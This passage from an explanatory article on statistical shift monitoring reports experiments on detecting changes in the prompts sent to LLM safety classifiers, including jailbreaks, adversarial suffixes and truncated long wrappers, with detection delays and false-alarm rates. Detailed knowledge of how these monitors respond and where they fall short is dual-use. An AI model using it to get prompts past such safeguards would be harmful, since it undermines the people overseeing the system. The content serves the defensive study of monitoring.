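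In their experiments this assumption held only about half the time, but the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. On four data sets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts that it would have detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the earlier method used estimated errors directly, the corresponding figures were 67% and 41%. In the second experiment, which moved income classifiers between US states and years, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the earlier method with estimated errors. About 2% of the new method's alarms were false.

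An outbreak can violate the assumption badly. On ordinary days, the dengue classifier's positive calls are wrong more often than its negative ones, so a second model given only the hard labels would mark the positive calls as suspicious. During the outbreak, correct positive calls would rise from 21% to 48% of all cases, and the monitor would count the increase as new errors. The method is also meant for thresholds at which at most 20% of suspicious cases have low error, but 62.5% of the clinic's positive calls are correct before the outbreak.

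### Monitoring safety classifiers

Safety classifiers check prompts to language models for harmful requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the classifiers' scores reveal a change in the prompts. The experiment had 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

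The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and took its alarm threshold from 50 streams without a shift. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift had no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream.

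The average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. The table gives the average delay for each classifier and type of shift.

| Classifier | Paraphrased | Mixed languages | Long wrappers | Real jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
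| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

These delays reflect changes in both the class mix and the wording, because the early prompts were all harmless and the later ones mostly harmful. The long-wrapper column shows that a change in wording alone can trigger the alarm. In that test, the software cut each text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, but the monitor still raised the alarm. A KS alarm therefore shows that the scores have changed, but not which kind of shift changed them.

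Leong also compared the KS monitor with a betting test on the scores. In an earlier version of the paper, betting seemed better at detecting a small proportion of shifted prompts, but it used a larger reference sample than KS. When both methods used the same 500 reference scores, KS was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for betting.

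The betting test needs the average score on ordinary days, just as the clinic's bet needs q₀. In simulations, the false-alarm rate over 500 prompts was at most 0.8% when the test used the exact average, 1.0% to 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% when it was estimated from 2,000. The reference prompts must also resemble real traffic. For the KS monitor, adding other kinds of harmless prompts, such as creative writing, raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the new mix lowered it to 2.6%.

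A CUSUM on the scores was much more sensitive than the KS monitor to a small, lasting change in the mix. In a simulation where 4% of prompts came from the shifted group, the CUSUM raised the alarm after about 930 prompts. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. The CUSUM's advantage may not carry over to mixed traffic, where its false-alarm rate was 6.6% in one version of an experiment and nearly 100% in another.

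### A betting monitor for text and images

Zhou and colleagues address the harder problem of not knowing beforehand what might change. Before each new text or image, their gambler studies the earlier ones and chooses a function that should have higher values after the suspected change. The return on the bet is the function's value for the new text or image minus the function's average over a calibration set of ordinary ones. The gambler can't use the calibration set to choose the function.

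One version of the gambler looks for changes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts or images. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers may have become more or less common. A third averages the wealth of the first two.

The researchers tested these monitors on three kinds of data:

- **Restaurant reviews.** The share of reviews that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor was the fastest, and it found questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.
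- **Bird photographs.** In one test, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%. In another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The combined monitor was the fastest in both.
- **Clinical notes.** An AI system drafted notes for rheumatologists, who then edited them. After an update to the system, the combined and embedding-based monitors were the fastest to detect a change in the edits.

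These monitors were faster than ones that looked for a change in a direction fixed in advance. In the clinical notes, many questions were about unnecessary content in the drafts or its removal, and the average share of "yes" answers to them fell from 79% to 60%. The staff who ran the system found these questions more useful than an unexplained alarm.

The tests on reviews and birds use label shifts, because the researchers changed only how often they selected cases with a given attribute. The language model's answers act as hard labels for that attribute, so the question-based monitor can describe a change in a class's share if the model's error rates stay the same. The embedding-based monitor doesn't describe what changed. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider might replace the language model without notice, which would invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. They also note that a question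 may describe something that changed along with the real cause.

The guarantee is only approximate even with a stable model, because the calibration set is finite. In simulations, 30 ordinary cases were enough to keep the mean time to false alarm above its target, but that mean is taken over many calibration sets, and a clinic has only one. With 30 old cases, the dengue clinic's estimate of q₀ would have a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. If the estimate were that much too low, the bet size used in these experiments (b = 0.5) would tend to make money before any outbreak.
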